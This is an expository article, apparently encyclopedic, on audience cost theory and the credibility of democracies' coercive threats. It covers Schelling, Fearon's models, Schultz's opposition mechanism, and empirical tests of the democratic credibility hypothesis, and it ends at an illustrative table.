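# Audience costs and democracies' coercive threats against weaker states

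## Why threats between states are hard to believe

In international relations, coercion means using threats or limited force to change what another state chooses to do. One state, the challenger, makes a demand and threatens harm if it does not get its way. The other state, the target, must comply or resist. Carrying out the threat would usually hurt the challenger too, so the target's choice depends largely on whether it thinks the challenger would do it. According to audience cost theory, an elected leader's public threat is believable because voters punish leaders who threaten and then back down. The audience cost is the part of that punishment the leader would have avoided by never making the threat.

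Scholars use audience cost theory to explain the democratic peace, the pattern that democracies seldom if ever fight wars against each other (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco 2018, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*). If elected leaders can show clearly what they would fight for, two democracies in a dispute are less likely to misjudge each other and end up in a war neither wanted.

### Coercion and brute force

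The American economist Thomas Schelling, who drew many of the field's basic distinctions, separates brute force from coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He describes the difference as one between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Brute force overcomes an enemy's strength without needing his cooperation, while coercion works by influencing his choices. In Schelling's example, a police officer can disable a man with blows, but to make him walk to jail, the officer needs a hold that hurts until he walks.

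The American-led confrontation with Iraq in 1990 and 1991 involved both coercion and brute force. The United States demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait and threatened war. Saddam Hussein refused, so coercion failed, and the coalition then drove his army out by force.

A threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. A target that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to give in, so Schelling pairs every threat with an assurance that the target will escape punishment and further demands if it complies.

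### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is coercion meant to keep a target from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is meant to make a target change what it is doing or give something up. Schelling explains the difference with two cars in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his 1966 book. A driver who parks across a road deters, because he can sit still and leave the next driver to decide whether to crash. A driver who wants the parked car out of the way has a harder task. He must be going too fast to stop while the other driver still has time to move.

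A compellent threat needs a deadline that leaves time to comply, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. The demand is also harder to make clear, because "go back" leaves open how far, unlike "stop where you are." Assurances are weaker too. A state that deters shows good faith every day it does not shoot, but one that demands a retreat of a mile cannot easily prove that it will not demand a second mile afterwards.

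The line between deterring a state and compelling it is not always clear, because the parties may disagree about what the status quo is. The United States saw its threats against China in the 1950s as deterrence in defence of Taiwan. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, two critics of the early statistical work on deterrence, argued that China saw the same threats as an attempt to force it to accept its own division.

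### The bluffing problem

Resolve is how willing a state is to endure the losses of fighting over the issue at stake. Credibility is how likely others think the state is to carry out a threat or promise. A state can have strong resolve but little credibility. In 1950, for example, China was willing to fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea, and it tried to warn them. The Americans kept advancing and ended up at war with China. Schelling could not say whether they had missed the warning, misunderstood it or disbelieved it.

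James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows why states tend to fail to solve this problem by telling each other what they would fight over, even when they are all rational and would like to avoid a war. The following example uses Fearon's structure with illustrative numbers.

States A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. A can seize any share of it, and B must then accept the loss or fight. Each side has an even chance of winning the whole territory in a war, so war is worth 50 to each before costs. War would cost B 5 if it is resolved and 30 if it is unresolved. A resolved B therefore expects 45 from a war and will fight if A takes more than 55. An unresolved B expects only 20 and will accept a loss of up to 80. Only B knows which type it is. If A knew too, it would take exactly 55 from a resolved B or exactly 80 from an unresolved one, and there would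 be no war.

B could announce in advance that it will fight if A takes more than 55. If A believed this and took only 55, an unresolved B could keep 45 instead of 20 by making the same announcement, so it would make it. A therefore hears the same words from both kinds of B and learns nothing from them. Its best move is the same as if B had kept quiet. If A's losses from war would be 10, and A thinks the chance that B is unresolved is better than three in eight, its best move is to take 80 and risk war.

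Fearon proves more generally that if making an announcement does not itself leave B worse off, then in any equilibrium where A does not choose its demand at random, A demands the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if the two could not communicate. He uses this to explain why German leaders in 1914 could not find out by asking Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. The Germans had no good reason to trust the reply. A state may also hide its resolve to avoid looking like the aggressor or to protect its chances of a successful first strike.

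Announcements become informative when they expose a state to some loss, particularly one large enough to deter a state that lacks resolve from making the same announcement. Fearon lists five common ways to create this exposure: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and creating a domestic political penalty for the leader if the announcement proves false. Audience cost theory is about the last of these.

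### Schelling's answer: giving up the freedom to retreat

Schelling had earlier considered the same difficulty from the position of a bargainer who wants to be believed. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), starts from the apparent paradox that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of his own freedom to act.

In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I will not go above $16,000" is useless, because the seller knows it is false. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all. That is more than the house is worth to him, so his claim is now true. If the seller can see the bet and cannot undo it, he has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling notes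 that the seller might be able to undo it, for instance by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

A state that threatens war often would not want to carry out the threat when the moment came, because war would hurt it too. It still has a reason to commit itself beforehand, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. Schelling borrows a phrase from accident law to explain how the state making the threat tries to leave its target with the "last clear chance" to avoid war. In one version of this, which political scientists now call "tying hands", leaders make a threat believable by adding a penalty that they suffer only if they back down.

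Schelling's best-known case is the garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. Some 7,000 American troops could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling writes that they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. Loopholes in a commitment undermine this effect. The West was unmistakably committed to the western sectors, but its commitment to the city as a whole was vague. When the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments chose an interpretation of their obligations that did not require them to knock it down.

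A government can also bind itself politically by staking its honour and reputation on a response. Schelling interprets the 1955 resolution in which the US Congress backed the defence of Formosa (Taiwan) as a ceremony to make such a commitment, meant mainly for Chinese and Soviet observers. He adds that a government can make only a limited number of these commitments, because each would carry less weight if Congress passed one for every small piece of the world.

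Schelling observes that union leaders sometimes stir up their members before a wage negotiation until the negotiators would lose their positions if they settled for less than they had demanded. National representatives seem to do something similar when they make public statements that rouse a domestic opinion "that permits no concessions to be made". The tactic works only if the public knows both what the negotiator first demanded and what he finally accepted. It also risks deadlock if both sides use it or if one side demands more than the other can concede.

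He says very little about democracies. He suggests that democracies and totalitarian states may differ in how well they can use public opinion to bind themselves, but he doesn't say which is better at it. The claim that democracies have the advantage came later, after Fearon formally modeled the mechanism in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994).

### How often compellent threats work, and against whom

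For decades researchers studied deterrence far more than compellence, and the standard data sets on international disputes did not distinguish the two. The political scientist Todd Sechser filled this gap with a data set of 210 episodes of compellent threats between the end of the First World War and 2001. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) defines a compellent threat as an explicit demand by one state that another change the status quo in some material way, with a threat of military force if it does not.

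Sechser specifies "material" because states can dispute what the status quo is. If a state seizes an island and then warns the previous owner to drop its claim, the owner can comply by doing nothing, so Sechser treats the warning as deterrence. He also leaves out threats between states already at war, threats against rebels and terrorist groups, and threats with no stated demand. He keeps threats that look in hindsight like bluffs or pretexts, because the target could not have known this at the time. Including them makes the data more useful for studying credibility, since a target has to consider whether a threat is a bluff.

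Sechser also counts threats made in private. Attorney General Robert Kennedy made the most explicit American threat of the Cuban missile crisis in a meeting with the Soviet ambassador, and voters are unlikely to punish a leader for backing down from a threat they never heard. Still, Sechser found contemporary press coverage for more than 90% of his cases, so most of these confrontations were at least visible to the public.

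In Sechser's main measure, a threat succeeds when the target voluntarily complies with the main substance of the demands. Partial compliance doesn't count, nor do cases like Kuwait, where the challenger got what it wanted by force. By this standard, challengers succeeded in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4%. Two earlier studies of deterrent threats made on behalf of another country found success rates of about 59% and 50%. These higher rates fit the common belief that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative because states may use the two kinds of threat in quite different circumstances.

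The data also fit the bluffing problem. Threats succeeded half the time when the challenger mobilized troops or made some other show of force, but in only 6 of 48 episodes when it did not. This difference can't be attributed to costly signals alone, because governments that mobilize are probably the ones that care most about the issue, and a mobilized army is also better placed to attack.

Most compellent threats are made against weaker states. Minor powers were the target in 85.1% of the challenger-target pairs in the data, and in 163 of the 210 episodes the challenger spent more on its military than the target did. This is roughly what one would expect, because a state that wants to take something from another, or change its policy, needs the means to hurt it. Few small countries can credibly threaten a great power with invasion.

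Stronger challengers did worse. Those that outspent their targets succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 59.6% for those that did not. This comparison doesn't adjust for which threats leaders chose to make, which may explain much of the difference. A weak state probably threatens a stronger one only when it has unusual reason to expect success, whereas a strong state can take more chances. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that military superiority alone makes a threat persuasive.

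Schelling's remarks on American commitments suggest part of the reason threats between states are hard to believe. He wrote that nobody doubted federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. The army was the same in both cases, but the United States seemed to have less at stake in France. A small state facing a large one is often in the Frenchmen's position. It knows the large state has the forces to carry out its threat, but cannot tell whether the government cares enough about the dispute to go to war. Even if the government does, the small state may have its own reasons to resist.

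## The 1994 model and the claimed advantage of democracies

Fearon's 1994 article turns Schelling's remark about roused public opinion into a game between two leaders in a public crisis. Both want a prize that they cannot divide. At every moment each can attack, back down or escalate, where escalating means keeping the confrontation going. An attack by either side starts a war. If one backs down, the other gets the prize, and the one who backed down suffers an audience cost that is larger the longer the crisis has lasted.

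Each leader knows their own state's cost of war but can only guess the other's. At first the audience cost of backing down is almost zero, so nearly every leader would prefer it to war. As the crisis continues, the audience cost grows to exceed the cost of war, first for leaders whose cost of war is low and later for others. Eventually the crisis reaches a horizon, after which no leader still in it will back down, so the two states fight if both leaders remain.

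*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) restates the 1994 model before changing one of its assumptions. In the model, leaders never back down if war would cost them less than the audience cost they would face at the horizon. Those for whom war would cost more all back down before the horizon, at moments their opponents cannot predict.

### What each side learns by waiting

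Suppose a democracy and an autocracy dispute a prize worth 1 to each. The cost of war to each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The democracy's audience cost grows by 0.08 a week and the autocracy's by 0.025.

A leader who plans to back down eventually will hold out a little longer only if the chance that the other side gives way first makes up for the added audience cost. At the start of the crisis, another week adds 0.08 to the democracy's cost of backing down, so the autocracy must give way at a rate of about 8% a week to make waiting worthwhile. For the autocracy to wait, the democracy must give way at a rate of only 2.5% a week. Both required rates fall slowly as the crisis goes on, because a leader whose opponent gives way also avoids a growing audience cost.

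At these rates, 80% of democratic leaders are still holding out after ten weeks. The democracy's audience cost has reached 0.8 by then, so the same share would rather fight than back down. Ten weeks is therefore the horizon. The autocracy's audience cost is only 0.25 at that point, so 25% of autocratic leaders would fight. If autocratic leaders conceded only at the required rate, 56% would still be holding out. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, 55% of autocratic leaders concede at the start, which reduces the share still holding out at ten weeks to 25%.

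The democracy learns about the autocracy from how long it holds out. Before the crisis, the democracy puts the chance that the autocracy would fight to the end at 25%. If the autocracy does not concede at once, its estimate rises to 56%, and after five weeks without a concession it reaches 78%. After ten weeks, each side is certain that the other would rather fight than retreat, so neither has reason to keep waiting and attacking becomes rational. This happens in 20% of these crises.

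The democracy does better because its audience cost grows faster. Once the crisis is under way, 44% of the remaining autocratic leaders would back down by week ten if the democracy held out, compared with 20% of democratic leaders if the autocracy held out. Fearon proves that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

He also finds that publicly known differences in military power and in how much each side has at stake have no direct effect once a crisis has begun. In the example, the weekly rate at which each state backs down does not depend on how either would fare in a war. A known military advantage instead affects how often the weaker side concedes at the start. A weak state that stands firm anyway has shown that it is unusually willing to fight, so the stronger state can no longer count on its advantage to make the other back down.

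It is less clear from the model whether two democracies are unlikely to fight each other. If both states' audience costs grew by 0.08 a week, the horizon would come after just under eight weeks, compared with nearly 25 weeks if both grew by 0.025. This matches a prediction that Özyurt credits to Fearon, that crises between democracies should go through fewer steps of escalation. But the chance of war is 38% in both cases, because raising both states' audience costs in the same proportion only speeds up the crisis. Fearon says only that clearer signals might ease the security dilemma between democracies, in which each state's defensive preparations tend to alarm the other.

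### Why democracies

Fearon thought leaders could face audiences other than voters, and his examples include kings, rival ministers, Senate committees and politburos. But he offered as a working hypothesis that elected leaders can generate audience costs more easily. The usual reasoning is that elections give the public a regular and safe way to remove a leader who has embarrassed the country, while people who want to punish a dictator have to organize against him at some risk.

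In the 1994 model, the side whose audience cost grows faster has the advantage. The claim that this side is the democracy is a separate one about politics, and it could be wrong even if the model is right.

### Revealing resolve and creating it

A simpler, single-round game shows that audience costs can make a threat believable in two ways. The challenger decides whether to make a public threat. If it does, the target concedes or resists. If the target resists, the challenger fights or retreats. The challenger is resolved with probability 0.4, and only it knows whether it is resolved.

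| Outcome | Resolved challenger | Unresolved challenger | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target concedes | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| War | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Challenger retreats | minus the audience cost | minus the audience cost | 0 |

Without an audience cost, an unresolved challenger loses nothing by threatening and then retreating. If every challenger threatens, a target that resists faces a 0.4 chance of war and an expected loss of 0.6. Conceding would mean a loss of 1, so the target always resists. Resolved challengers then fight, and war breaks out 40% of the time.

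If the audience cost is 0.2 and the target resists, an unresolved challenger still retreats, because losing 0.2 is better than losing 0.3 in a war. A resolved challenger fights, because it gains 0.1 from war.

The target loses 1 if it concedes. If it resists, it loses 1.5 if the challenger fights and nothing if the challenger backs down, so it is indifferent when the chance of a fight is two in three. If unresolved challengers never bluffed, the target would believe every threat and concede, which would make bluffing profitable. If they always bluffed, the target would always resist, and every bluff would lose 0.2. So in equilibrium they bluff just often enough to leave the target indifferent. Of every 100 challengers, 40 are resolved, and all 40 threaten. For two-thirds of threats to be real, there must be 60 threats, so 20 of the 60 unresolved challengers, or one in three, bluff.

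The target must in turn leave the unresolved challenger indifferent between bluffing and keeping quiet. If the target concedes with probability p, a bluff gains 1 with probability p and loses 0.2 otherwise. The challenger is indifferent when p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/6. The chance of war falls from 40% to 33% because resolved challengers sometimes get the prize without fighting.

Here the audience cost reveals resolve by discouraging some unresolved challengers from threatening. A threat therefore raises the target's estimate of the probability that the challenger is resolved from 40% to 67%. A larger audience cost makes the target concede more often, but it still concedes only 23% of the time when the cost is just below 0.3.

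If the audience cost is above 0.3, an unresolved challenger would lose more by retreating than the 0.3 it would lose in a war, so the audience cost makes it willing to fight too. The target knows that any challenger will carry out its threat, and it always concedes because a loss of 1 is better than a loss of 1.5. All challengers threaten, and there is no war. The target learns nothing from the threat about which type of challenger it faces, and still thinks there is a 40% chance that the challenger was resolved to begin with.

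When a democracy's threat works, observers cannot tell from the outcome alone whether voters deterred the government from bluffing or left it unable to retreat. A government that cannot retreat could end up in a war it did not want.

### When the target will not concede

The peaceful result above 0.3 requires a target that prefers conceding to war. Suppose instead that half of all targets would lose 2 by conceding, perhaps because the government would fall. War costs these targets only 1.5, so they would fight rather than concede, however credible the threat. The challenger cannot tell which kind of target it faces.

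With an audience cost of 0.4, an unresolved challenger that makes a threat has an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 0.3 in a war. It gains 0.35 on average, so it makes the threat. War then breaks out half the time. In 60% of these wars the challenger is unresolved and would have done better not to threaten. It fights only because it would lose 0.4 by backing down, compared with 0.3 by fighting.

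With the smaller audience cost of 0.2, unresolved challengers retreat when they meet resistance, and the chance of war is one in three. The larger audience cost therefore makes war more likely in this case, but it would make war less likely if fewer than a third of targets were unwilling to concede. Whether a larger audience cost prevents war depends on how many targets will concede once they believe the threat, which audience cost theory does not determine.

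### Tying hands and sinking costs

The examples so far fix the size of the audience cost in advance, but real leaders have some control over it, since they can either issue a vague warning or promise military action in a televised speech. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares tying hands in this way with sinking costs, where leaders spend money at the start, for example on mobilizing troops, and cannot get it back.

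He finds that leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal. A third of the unresolved challengers bluffed in the one-round example, but the result changes when the challenger can choose its audience cost. A resolved challenger will fight if the target resists, so it never expects to incur the audience cost and loses nothing by choosing one above 0.3. If a challenger stops at 0.2, the target can infer that it wanted to keep a way out and will resist, so the challenger gains nothing from the smaller commitment.

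Fearon says that this reasoning does not seem to apply in every real case, and calls this a puzzle. This may be partly because leaders cannot control their audience costs so precisely. A president may not know how angry voters would be about a retreat, and a foreign government probably knows even less.

His other main result is that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though being able to do so creates a greater risk of war. Suppose the target doubts whether the challenger values a territory at 1 or at 0.5. A challenger that sinks costs to prove it values the territory at 1 has to spend slightly more than 0.5, because a challenger with the lower value would spend up to 0.5 for a certain win. Even if the target concedes, the challenger has used up just over half of its gain. A challenger that ties its hands spends nothing if the target concedes, so it keeps the whole gain.

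That makes tying hands attractive to more leaders, including some who care only moderately about the issue. If their opponent does not give way, they have to fight or incur audience costs by retreating. Sinking costs wastes more, but it does not make retreat any worse.

Many military moves send both kinds of signal. Moving an army to a border costs money whatever happens, but it also prepares the state to fight, and a leader who brings the army home without gaining anything may suffer politically. When a mobilization succeeds, it is therefore hard to tell which kind of signal persuaded the target.

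### Why voters would punish a retreat

In his 1994 model, Fearon assumes that leaders are penalized for backing down and does not derive the penalty from what voters want. In the one-round example, an unresolved challenger would lose 0.3 in a war, so a leader who retreats spares the country that loss. Voters who care about their own welfare seem to have reason to be grateful for this. If the target expects voters to forgive the leader, there is no audience cost, and the threat is no more believable than any other announcement.

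Voters might gain from promising in advance to punish retreats, because the promise would strengthen their leader's bargaining position abroad. But once the leader has retreated, that benefit is gone, and voters need some other reason to carry out the punishment, just as the leader needed a reason to carry out the threat.

Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, explains why voters might punish a leader who backs down from a threat. He models the crisis and the next election together, and assumes that a leader's ability affects how crises turn out. Voters cannot observe ability, so they judge it from the outcome. Competent leaders have better prospects than less competent ones if they act on their threats. A leader who fails to act therefore looks less competent, and voters have reason to prefer someone else.

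Suppose half of all leaders are competent. When a target resists, competent leaders carry out their threats 90% of the time and the others do so 50% of the time. Of 100 leaders whose threats meet resistance, 5 competent ones and 25 others retreat. A leader who has just retreated therefore has a one in six chance of being competent, while an untested replacement has an even chance. Voters do better to replace the leader, even if they are glad to have avoided the war.

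This makes the punishment rational, but it depends on what voters believe about competent leaders. If they thought able leaders were quicker to recognize a bad war and get out of it, the same reasoning would lead them to reward a retreat. In Smith's argument, voters also do not value consistency for its own sake. They punish a broken threat because it is evidence about the leader's ability, and better evidence could outweigh it.

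Other theorists emphasize reputation. Özyurt cites work by Anne Sartori, and by Alexandra Guisinger and Smith, in which a leader who backs down loses credibility in later disputes. Replacing the leader could then help the country directly, but voters gain much less if foreign governments attach the bad reputation to the state rather than the person.

Voters also need to know enough to judge how their leader handled a crisis. In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev (2006) traces audience costs to citizens' ability to punish leaders for policies that citizens would reject if they had the same information as the government. They can learn about a policy from politicians, who may have reasons to mislead them, or from the media, which may be inaccurate or biased. On this view, elections alone are not enough to produce audience costs, because voters who hear only the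 government's account of a crisis may not realize that their leader retreated, or may not be able to tell whether the retreat was a mistake.

Whether voters would punish a retreat is also hard to infer from public opinion. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* models the rules voters could use to reward and punish leaders, and finds that these rules need not match what voters wanted before the crisis. A public that prefers peace might still punish a leader for retreating if punishment gives leaders better incentives. So a poll showing opposition to a war does not establish that backing down would be politically safe.

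### The opposition as a source of information

In *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998), the American political scientist Kenneth Schultz proposed a different reason why democratic threats might be believable. In his model, an opposition party knows more than the foreign target about whether the government is willing to fight. The opposition publicly supports or opposes the threat, and voters later judge both it and the government by how the crisis turned out.

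The opposition wants to win the next election, so it tries to take the position that the outcome will vindicate. If the government is bluffing, the opposition can gain by dissenting. Its dissent encourages the target to resist, the government has to retreat, and the opposition can say that it warned against the policy. If the government is resolved and has good prospects in a war, the opposition does better to support the threat. Dissent is risky in this case because the target may resist and the government may win, leaving the opposition on record against a successful policy.

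When the opposition backs the government despite having a reason to embarrass it, the target can infer that the threat is probably real. A government that expects the opposition to expose its bluffs will also bluff less. In the one-round example, if the opposition always supported resolved challengers and always opposed bluffs, the target would concede to every supported threat. Unresolved challengers would stop making threats, and there would be no war.

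That is an extreme case. The opposition may know little about the government's intentions, or may support any threat because the public has rallied behind the leader. The target then learns very little from its support. Still, Schultz concludes that, in general, a strategic opposition lowers the chance of war by revealing information. Ramsay's *Politics at the Water's Edge* (2004) also models an election contest during a crisis and finds that domestic opposition can reveal an incumbent's private information to a rival state.

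Schultz and Fearon both predict that democratic threats should be more believable on average, but they disagree about why and when. Fearon argues that the advantage depends on how badly a retreat would hurt the leader, while Schultz argues that it depends on what the opposition does. In Schultz's account, a united democracy should be especially convincing, while a divided one may be less convincing than an autocracy that can keep its disagreements private. Schultz later tested his explanation on records of international disputes. A finding that democratic threats work better would not by itself show that audience costs were responsible, because the opposition mechanism predicts the same result.

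### When larger audience costs do not help

In Fearon's 1994 game, a state always does better if it can generate larger audience costs. In later models, whether larger audience costs help depends on the other side's options and on what makes leaders stubborn.

Bahar Leventoglu and Ahmer Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, show that when both sides can make public demands, they can face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each follows its own interest and both end up worse off. Suppose two governments are dividing something worth 100. If neither makes a public demand, they split it equally. If only one publicly demands 70, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both publicly demand 70, they eventually settle for 50 each, but each leader loses 15 in audience costs for accepting less than they demanded, which leaves each with 35.

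Each government does better by making its demand public, whatever the other does. It gets 70 instead of 50 if the other keeps quiet, and 35 instead of 30 if the other also makes a public demand. But both would prefer 50 to 35, so they would gain from agreeing to keep their demands private. Schelling had warned that public commitments could lead to deadlock if both sides used them, and Leventoglu and Tarar show why both sides may still use them.

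Özyurt finds that a faster-growing audience cost can hurt a state even when its opponent's is smaller. The model keeps Fearon's moves and payoffs but changes why some leaders refuse to back down. In Fearon's version, they refuse because war would cost them less than retreating. Özyurt adds leaders who refuse for reasons unrelated to the cost of war, perhaps because powerful groups at home would never accept retreat. Other leaders can try to pass for one of these stubborn leaders by holding out.

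As in the ten-week example, a democracy whose audience cost grows quickly will keep waiting only if the autocracy is fairly likely to give way soon. If flexible autocratic leaders mostly give way early, one who is still holding out looks increasingly likely to be stubborn. The autocracy therefore builds a reputation for stubbornness faster than the democracy does.

This matters little if the democracy's audience cost soon grows large enough that it would rather fight. If war is so costly that this would take a long time, the contest of reputations settles the crisis first, and the audience cost has made waiting worse for the democracy without making its threat to fight believable. Özyurt shows that the democracy has the advantage only if the value of the prize divided by the cost of war is greater than the odds that a leader is stubborn. For example, if the prize is worth 1 and each leader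 has a 40% chance of being stubborn, the odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or two-thirds. The democracy then has the advantage if war would cost less than 1.5, and the autocracy has it if war would cost more.

Differences in how fast audience costs grow cause this problem. If two states' audience costs grow at the same speed, the state whose costs start higher always has the advantage. Özyurt suggests that a free press may make political pressure build faster as a crisis escalates, which on this model could help a democracy in one crisis and hurt it in another. This would give leaders a reason to be selective about when they commit themselves publicly. Özyurt contrasts President George H. W. Bush's explicit threats over Kuwait with the vague positions that he and President Clinton took on Bosnia.

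In *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, Liu (2021) asks when a mediator could rule out war entirely in a dispute over something the two sides can divide. Each leader privately knows how well their state would do in a war. If war is ruled out, the mediator cannot use the threat of it to deter leaders from exaggerating. All leaders will say whatever brings them the best settlement after subtracting audience costs, so their statements do not reveal how strong their states are.

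A settlement that is certain to avoid war must therefore satisfy the strongest possible leader on each side. If each of these leaders would expect to get 60 from a war over something worth 100, no division can satisfy both, whatever audience costs they face. Liu notes that audience costs can still be useful when the parties accept some risk of war. In Fearon's game, too, waiting is informative because the crisis may end in war.

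These results show what can happen under particular assumptions, but not how often it happens. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco try to estimate the overall effect of audience costs by fitting a model of crises to historical data. They find that larger audience costs give a state more reason to start disputes, because its threats are more believable, but give its potential opponents less reason to start disputes with it. They estimate that the second effect is larger, so higher audience costs would make the world more peaceful. They also find that audience costs depend on press freedom, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and whether the two countries are long-standing rivals, so the same democracy may face a large audience cost in one dispute and a small one in another.

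## Testing the claim on records of disputes and threats, 1996 to 2018

If Fearon and Schultz are right, targets should give in to democracies more often than to other states. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser later named this prediction the democratic credibility hypothesis. Between 1996 and 2001, several studies of historical records appeared to confirm it. In 2012, Downes and Sechser looked only at explicit compellent threats and found no democratic advantage. Scholars still dispute how much this counts against audience cost theory, largely because leaders choose which threats to make.

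### The early evidence

In one of the first tests, *An Empirical Test of the Audience Cost Proposition* (1996), Joe Eyerman and Robert Hart found that crises between two democracies went through fewer stages of escalation than other crises did, as Fearon's 1994 model predicts. But they acknowledged that democracies may also escalate less because they regard threats against each other as illegitimate.

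In *Audience Costs and Interstate Crises* (1999), Peter Partell and Glenn Palmer examined which side backs down in a crisis. Nobody could observe audience costs directly, so they used measures of democracy as a proxy. They found that states that scored higher on these measures were more likely to have their opponents back down.

Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, looked for a test that would separate two theories about democracies. In the first, elections make leaders reluctant to fight because voters bear the costs of war, so targets should doubt democratic threats and resist them more often. In the second, elections and open opposition help a government show what it is willing to do, so targets should resist democratic threats less often because fewer of them are bluffs. Counting wars could not separate the two theories, since better signals might lead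 to either more or fewer wars.

Schultz used the Militarized Interstate Dispute data, a standard record of cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The sample covers 1,654 disputes between 1816 and 1980, and the outcome is whether the target responded with any military action. Schultz counted a state as democratic if it scored above 6 on a scale from −10 to 10. He adjusted the estimates for whether each state was a major power, whether the two were neighbours or allies, and what kind of change the initiator wanted.

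Outside the two world wars, targets responded militarily 62% of the time. Schultz estimates that a democratic initiator reduced the chance of a military response by almost a quarter. Being a major power rather than a minor one had about the same effect. Whether the target was also a democracy made no clear difference.

This result depends on leaving out disputes that took place during the world wars. Schultz separated them after a first look at the data showed that targets responded only 41% of the time in those years. When they are included, the estimated effect in the full sample is less than half as large and is not statistically significant. Schultz checked whether the difference arose because states already at war had no forces to spare for another dispute, and found that this did not explain it.

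Alternatively, democracies may pick targets that are unlikely to resist. They seldom have territorial disputes, which are especially likely to lead to war, so their leaders may have more freedom to choose their crises. Schultz adjusts for whether the initiator wanted territory or a policy change, but not for how much the target valued the particular territory or policy. Schultz tentatively rules out selective targeting based on a partial test.

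Even if the estimate is correct, the test cannot tell whether audience costs or Schultz's opposition mechanism produced it.

Christopher Gelpi and Michael Griesdorf reached a similar conclusion from different records in *Winners or Losers?* (2001), a study of which states prevailed in 422 international crises between 1918 and 1994. They found strong evidence that democracies benefit from their ability to generate audience costs. They also found support for the idea that democratic leaders select conflicts they will win. The second finding makes the first harder to interpret, since a leader who enters only winnable crises will have a good record whether or not anyone believes the threats.

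### Costs that leaders avoid paying

These studies are all indirect, since none shows a leader being punished for an empty threat. A more direct test would be to find leaders who made threats and backed down, count how many lost office as a result, and compare democracies with other states. Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, explains why this test would probably fail even if the theory were true.

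Leaders who have the most to lose from backing down have the strongest reasons to avoid it, either by making no threat or by fighting when the target resists. The retreats in the historical record therefore come disproportionately from leaders who did not expect to suffer much for backing down. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because we observe only the threats and retreats that leaders chose to risk.

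Suppose that democratic leaders' audience costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, and autocrats' are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, averaging 0.2. As in the earlier one-round example, a leader who lacks resolve would lose 0.3 in a war, so any such leader whose audience cost is above 0.3 fights rather than retreats. For simplicity, suppose that leaders below that level are all equally likely to be caught bluffing and retreat. A researcher who could measure the punishment perfectly would then find an average of 0.15 for both the democratic leaders and the autocrats who retreated, which understates both true averages and hides the difference between them.

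Schultz used a more realistic version of this exercise, a Monte Carlo simulation. He generated artificial cases with known audience costs, had the leaders in those cases act as a formal model predicts, and checked whether a standard test recovered the known values. In the simulations, the tests underestimated both the average audience cost and the gap in audience costs between democracies and other states.

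If audience costs were large enough, and leaders understood them, no leader would back down in public and no voter would have a chance to punish one. The record would look the same if leaders avoided retreats for another reason. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco note that this is why some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. Schultz's warning is a reason to treat missing evidence of punishment as only weak evidence against the theory, but it is not evidence for the theory.

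Studying how targets respond avoids part of this difficulty because researchers do not need to observe an audience cost. They still need records that show whether a state made a threat and whether the target gave in.

### Counting victories as successful threats

Downes and Sechser argued in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that the early studies relied on records containing few compellent threats, in which a state demands that another change its behaviour and threatens force if it does not. They read 294 narratives of militarized disputes and found such a threat in only 4.4%, or about 13. They also examined 1,000 pairs of opponents in the International Crisis Behavior data, another widely used source, and found compellent threats in 11.6%. Most of the remaining cases involved some hostile act but no compellent threat.

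A surprise attack or border incident can enter the dispute data even if no threat came before it. If the target does not respond militarily, that is very weak evidence about whether it would have believed a threat. Schultz found that the 1999 results did not change when he dropped disputes in which the initiator sought no change to the status quo, about 27% of the total. This partly answers the objection, but a state can want a change without issuing a demand, and it can use force without giving the target a chance to comply.

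Military response is also a flawed measure of whether a threat worked. A target that takes no military action may simply have ignored the demand, and one that does take military action may still give in. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba the day before Moscow agreed to withdraw its missiles. The shootdown counts as resistance under this measure, although the American threat worked.

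The crisis data record whether a state achieved its goals, but they don't separate the cases where the target gave in from those where the state took what it wanted by force. By this measure, the 1991 war over Kuwait counts as an American success, although the threat had failed.

This could easily make democratic threats look more effective than they are. The invented figures below describe the outcomes of 100 threats by democracies and 100 by other states.

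| Outcome | Democracies | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 30 | 35 |
| Target refuses, and the challenger wins by force | 25 | 10 |
| Target refuses, and the challenger does not get its way | 45 | 55 |

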